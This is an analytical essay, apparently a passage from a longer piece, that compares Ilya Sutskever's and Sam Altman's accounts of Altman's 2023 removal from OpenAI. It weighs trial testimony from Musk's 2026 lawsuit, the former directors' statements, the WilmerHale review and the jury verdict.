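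His criticism is fair, but it also applies to him. He was a director, he had been thinking about removing Altman for far longer than the process lasted, and he didn't want Altman to know about it. Fear of discovery gave the board a strong reason to hurry. Interviewing the people named in the memo would have slowed the directors down and made Altman more likely to hear about their discussions. Blaming inexperience overlooks how much of the rush came from the secrecy that Sutskever thought necessary.

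### His financial and other interests

Sutskever told the jury that his OpenAI stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. The latter makes him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). The stake's value in November 2023 is not public.

Molo's questions pointed to the possibility that Sutskever changed sides to protect his shares, which might have lost most of their value if the employees left. Asked whether he had been concerned on the Saturday after the firing about losing his equity, Sutskever said, "I was not concerned" (page 166).

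Nobody can check that answer directly. His vote for the firing makes it slightly more believable, since a man anxious about his shares would probably have voted differently. But he had not expected the staff to care much, so he may not have seen the vote as a financial risk until afterwards. Wang reports that Sutskever testified to turning down a $6 million annual salary at Google to join OpenAI, which is some evidence of his priorities in 2015 but weaker evidence of his priorities in 2023. Saving the company and saving his stake required the same action that weekend, so we can't infer from his conduct which mattered more to him.

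The legal fees look less important. He had received no bills from his lawyers, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying because "I don't know who else it would be." He denied that anyone at OpenAI had told him to hire the lawyers, and said he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there. Companies often pay the legal costs of former directors and officers. Agnolucci also did little to help OpenAI while he testified, repeatedly objecting to Eddy's questions about the memo.

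Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with OpenAI, at least for researchers and investors, and might gain if a court removed Altman. That interest could have coloured his testimony in 2025 and 2026, but it can't explain the memo, which he wrote before the company existed. His $7 billion stake in OpenAI also gave him a strong reason not to want it badly damaged.

Sutskever's trial testimony helped both sides. He helped Musk by repeating his criticisms of Altman. But he also testified that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that Musk had insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests when the founders discussed a for-profit structure in 2017. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he said. This testimony supported OpenAI on the central legal question in the case, in which Musk wanted $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft.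 Sutskever's financial interest in OpenAI may have influenced that part of his testimony. His criticisms of Altman are harder to explain that way, since he had nothing obvious to gain as a shareholder from telling a jury that the company's chief executive had a pattern of lying.

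## How does Altman's account differ, and what do others say?

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, the day after Sutskever. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, according to Bloomberg Government. Molo then named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived people: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

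That denial doesn't address any specific allegation. Much of Altman's reported testimony about the firing is similarly general. He told the jury how he felt, what he had intended and why he came back, but said very little about the incidents that led the board to act.

### What he told the jury

Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and insisted the cause was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he felt "badly for the misunderstandings", as Luciano-Adams reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (2026).

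How plausible this sounds depends on which accusation Altman was answering. Luciano-Adams writes that the directors cited a "consistent pattern of lying" in 2023, but that phrase comes from Sutskever's memo. The board publicly accused Altman only of not being "consistently candid". "Misunderstandings" might be a fair word if a busy chief executive left his directors uninformed through haste or carelessness, but it is a much less natural word for a pattern of lies.

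Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

Molo had a better example in Altman's 2023 testimony to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator. This resembles some of the directors' complaints, in that Altman left out something his listeners would probably have wanted to know, though it has nothing to do with the firing.

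Altman described the firing as "an incredible betrayal" and said he had been "very angry and hurt and upset". At first he did not want to go back, and he said he could have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft. He changed his mind because he loved the mission and what the company had built, and was "willing to run back into the burning building to try to save it". One of his main conditions was replacing the old board with one that was "stable" and "would work with me".

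OpenAI's lawyers thought the cross-examination was unfair. William Savitt, who led the defence, called Musk's case "character assassination" and said Altman had not had a real chance to defend himself. In a later brief, they accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. A hostile lawyer gives a witness little room to explain, but Savitt also questioned Altman, before and after Molo did, and could have asked him about the DSB dispute or any other incident. He mostly used the first session to show that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, which was more useful to the defence.

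### How his account has changed

Altman was conciliatory in the message announcing his return in November 2023, which OpenAI published. He called Sutskever "a guiding light of the field and a gem of a human being" and wrote, "I harbor zero ill will towards him." He also thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort in reaching a settlement. He had an obvious reason to be gracious, since he was trying to calm a company that had nearly collapsed. He did not discuss whether the board's accusation was true.

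On a podcast in 2024, Altman said that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Molo played the clip to the jury. Questioned again by Savitt, Altman pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

The podcast remark lends a little support to Sutskever, who kept the discussions secret because he feared that Altman would make them disappear. Altman agreed that the directors could not make their decision last. But employees and Microsoft were mainly responsible for reversing it, and they acted openly. Their revolt doesn't show that Altman would have quashed an inquiry if he had known of one.

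Altman's fullest written account is *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025. He described the firing as "a dream gone wrong" and wrote that in the days afterwards nobody on his side could get "satisfactory answers about what had happened, or why". He called the event "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and wished that he had "done things differently", but did not say how.

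By the trial, Altman had moved from praising the people who fired him to calling the firing a betrayal. The change may be smaller than it looks, because at trial he was describing how he had felt in 2023, and he could have felt betrayed then by people he later decided meant well. He accepted a share of the blame most clearly in the post. In court he expressed regret for the misunderstandings but emphasized his good intentions.

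Altman's explanation also became more definite. In the post he recalled being unable to find out why the board had acted, but at trial he attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. That explanation may have come from the WilmerHale review, whose published summary uses almost the same words. It is unlikely to have come from Sutskever, at least through the lawsuit, because Sutskever said at his deposition that the two had never discussed the case and had last spoken ten months to a year earlier.

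### The two accounts side by side

The table compares what each man has said in his public testimony, writings and interviews.

| Question | Sutskever | Altman | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Altman lie to his executives? | Yes, in a "consistent pattern" | Disagrees with the witnesses who said so | Disputed |
| Did he mislead the board? | Voted for the firing, which the board blamed on a lack of candour | Was not trying to deceive it, and regrets "misunderstandings" | Disputed, mainly over intent |
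| Did he set executives against one another? | Yes, and repeated this at trial | Rejects the memo's charges in general | Disputed in general, but not answered on the known examples |
| Did the board handle the removal well? | No, the process was "rushed" | No, the event was "a big failure of governance" | Agreed |
| Was OpenAI in danger afterwards? | Yes, and he signed the employee letter to save it | Yes, it was a "burning building" | Agreed |

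Sutskever and Altman disagree about what led to the firing but agree about its aftermath, including the danger to OpenAI. Their shared view of that danger suits them both, because it justifies Sutskever's change of sides and Altman's return on his own terms. It is probably still correct, since so many employees had threatened to leave and Murati also feared for the company.

Sutskever and Altman both criticised the process, but Sutskever blamed the directors' inexperience, while Altman blamed a wider group that included himself. Altman, however, was writing about the whole episode, not only the weeks before the vote.

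Sutskever's doubts about Altman's honesty predated Murati's screenshots. In 2017, during the founders' negotiations over a for-profit company, he and Brockman emailed Altman that they could not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much. "Your stated reasons have changed," they wrote, and they asked whether AGI was his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman told the jury that he had been thinking about running for governor of California. The email is evidence only of doubt, but Sutskever formed that doubt firsthand, six years before the memo. This makes it harder to argue that Murati talked him into mistrusting Altman, although she may have persuaded him to act.

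### What the former directors knew

Toner and McCauley could testify about what Altman told the board and what he left out, which the known parts of Sutskever's memo barely cover. In her video testimony, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* has a longer version of her answer, in which she also cited "his manipulation of board processes" and the concerns that two members of Altman's inner management team had brought to the board.

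Those two were presumably Sutskever and Murati, so that part of Toner's answer overlaps with the memo and should not count as separate evidence. The rest does not depend on them, because she was a director and had heard Altman's statements to the board herself.

Several of the directors' complaints were about things Altman had not told them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a short account of the firing, he did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman answered that he did not benefit from the fund. That may be true, but it does not explain why the directors had not known he owned it.

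The best-known omission is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But Toner and McCauley, who have no such connection, have made the same complaint.

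Altman wrote in his blog post that OpenAI had built ChatGPT as a demo and that its success came as a surprise. This suggests an innocent explanation, although he did not offer it as one. He may have expected a minor research release and not thought it worth the board's attention. That would be poor judgment about what directors need to know, and "miscommunication" would describe it reasonably well.

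Misunderstanding explains less well the cases where Altman told people something untrue. In the winter of 2022 he told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Murati described a similar episode involving Kwon and the DSB. Altman may have been misinformed or careless both times. Still, Toner and Murati, who held different positions, both describe him as overstating the extent to which a safety review had been passed or was unnecessary, and he has not publicly answered either account in detail.

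McCauley's evidence is similar to Toner's. Most of the six incidents she listed concerned the board, and she was among the witnesses who described Altman as untruthful at trial. Luciano-Adams reports that Molo also quoted former directors' accusations of a "toxic culture of lying". Like Toner, McCauley knew first-hand what Altman told the board, but she relied on Murati, Sutskever and their screenshots for events inside the company.

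Both women had reason to defend their decision, which almost destroyed the company and led to the loss of their own board seats, and it is easier to defend if Altman really was dishonest. Toner had a further reason for resentment if she knew that Altman had discussed removing her from the board that October. None of this makes their testimony false, and they had reached their view of Altman before they lost anything by it.

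### Nadella and Taylor

Nadella testified on 11 May that he had made his job offers to keep OpenAI from imploding and Microsoft from losing its investment. According to a Yahoo Finance headline, he also told the court that he was never given "clarity" on why the board had fired Altman. That headline is cited in *Altman takes the stand, calls Musk's departure a morale boost*, an article on the AI-written site The Slop News, so it is weak evidence for his exact words.

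The claim is evidence that the directors communicated badly, but it has little bearing on whether Altman was candid with them. It is easy to believe because they gave almost nobody a proper explanation. Nadella did not attend their private discussions or see what Altman had told them. He also had a great deal at stake, since Microsoft was a defendant and owned 27 percent of OpenAI by the time of the trial. According to Luciano-Adams, Altman's conditions for returning included vetting the new board with Nadella's approval.

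Bret Taylor, who became chair of that board, also testified at the trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Taylor has been one of Altman's firmest public supporters. In March 2024 he announced that the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI".

Taylor joined after the firing, so he had no firsthand knowledge of what Altman had said to Murati, Sutskever or the old directors. He could judge how Altman behaved afterwards, and he had seen the results of the review. But a chief executive who has just been reinstated after being fired for lack of candour has good reason to be careful with his new chair, so good behaviour after 2023 is weak evidence of how Altman behaved before. Taylor also had a reputational stake in the decision to keep Altman.

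The unanimity is more interesting than Taylor's own opinion because D'Angelo was still on the board. He had voted to fire Altman and was probably the director who had asked Sutskever for the memo. Four months later, he and the other directors endorsed Altman's leadership. He may have changed his mind about the accusations or decided that OpenAI could not survive a second attempt to remove Altman.

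### The WilmerHale review

The review was the only inquiry whose investigators could question nearly everyone involved. Taylor and Larry Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that they had interviewed him (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, page 311). He told Eddy that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge the integrity of the investigation.

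WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing. It ruled out several other explanations, including worries that OpenAI's products were unsafe, that the company was moving too fast, or that it had misinformed its investors and customers. Its finding agrees with Toner's early explanation, and with Sutskever's testimony that the trouble was how Altman ran the company.

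WilmerHale's lawyers were more specific than Sutskever about the process. They found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

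WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". So the directors did fire Altman because they thought he had not been candid, and were not using candour as a cover for some other motive. The finding does not establish that their belief was correct.

WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring dismissal, and the firm accepted that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". The finding could be correct whether Altman had misled people several times or not at all.

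OpenAI released a summary and kept the report private. The law firm evaluated the management issues raised with the old board, which presumably included at least some of the memo's accusations. It could have asked Kwon, Lightcap, Yoon and the other people whom Sutskever never approached. If it did, their answers would be the best evidence of whether the memo was accurate, but the public has not seen them.

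Another reason for caution is that Taylor and Summers, whose committee released the summary, had a strong interest in a conclusion that let the company move on. They had joined the board through the agreement that restored Altman, who had insisted on directors who would work with him. The summary mostly criticizes the old board's procedure, although the lawyers did not accuse the old directors of bad faith or dispute that they had lost trust in Altman.

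### The verdict

The trial did not settle the matter. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had passed.

To find that Musk sued too late, the jurors had to consider what he knew about OpenAI's plans and when he knew it. They did not have to decide whether Altman had misreported Kwon's opinion, set Pachocki against Sutskever or withheld information about ChatGPT from the board. A juror could have reached the same finding while believing that Altman lied habitually.

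A verdict on the merits might not have settled these questions either. Both claims before the court, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, concerned the use of OpenAI's charitable assets. Altman's honesty mattered mainly because it affected how far the jury should believe his testimony about the founders' promises and plans. Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal, but he would first have to get past the deadline there too.
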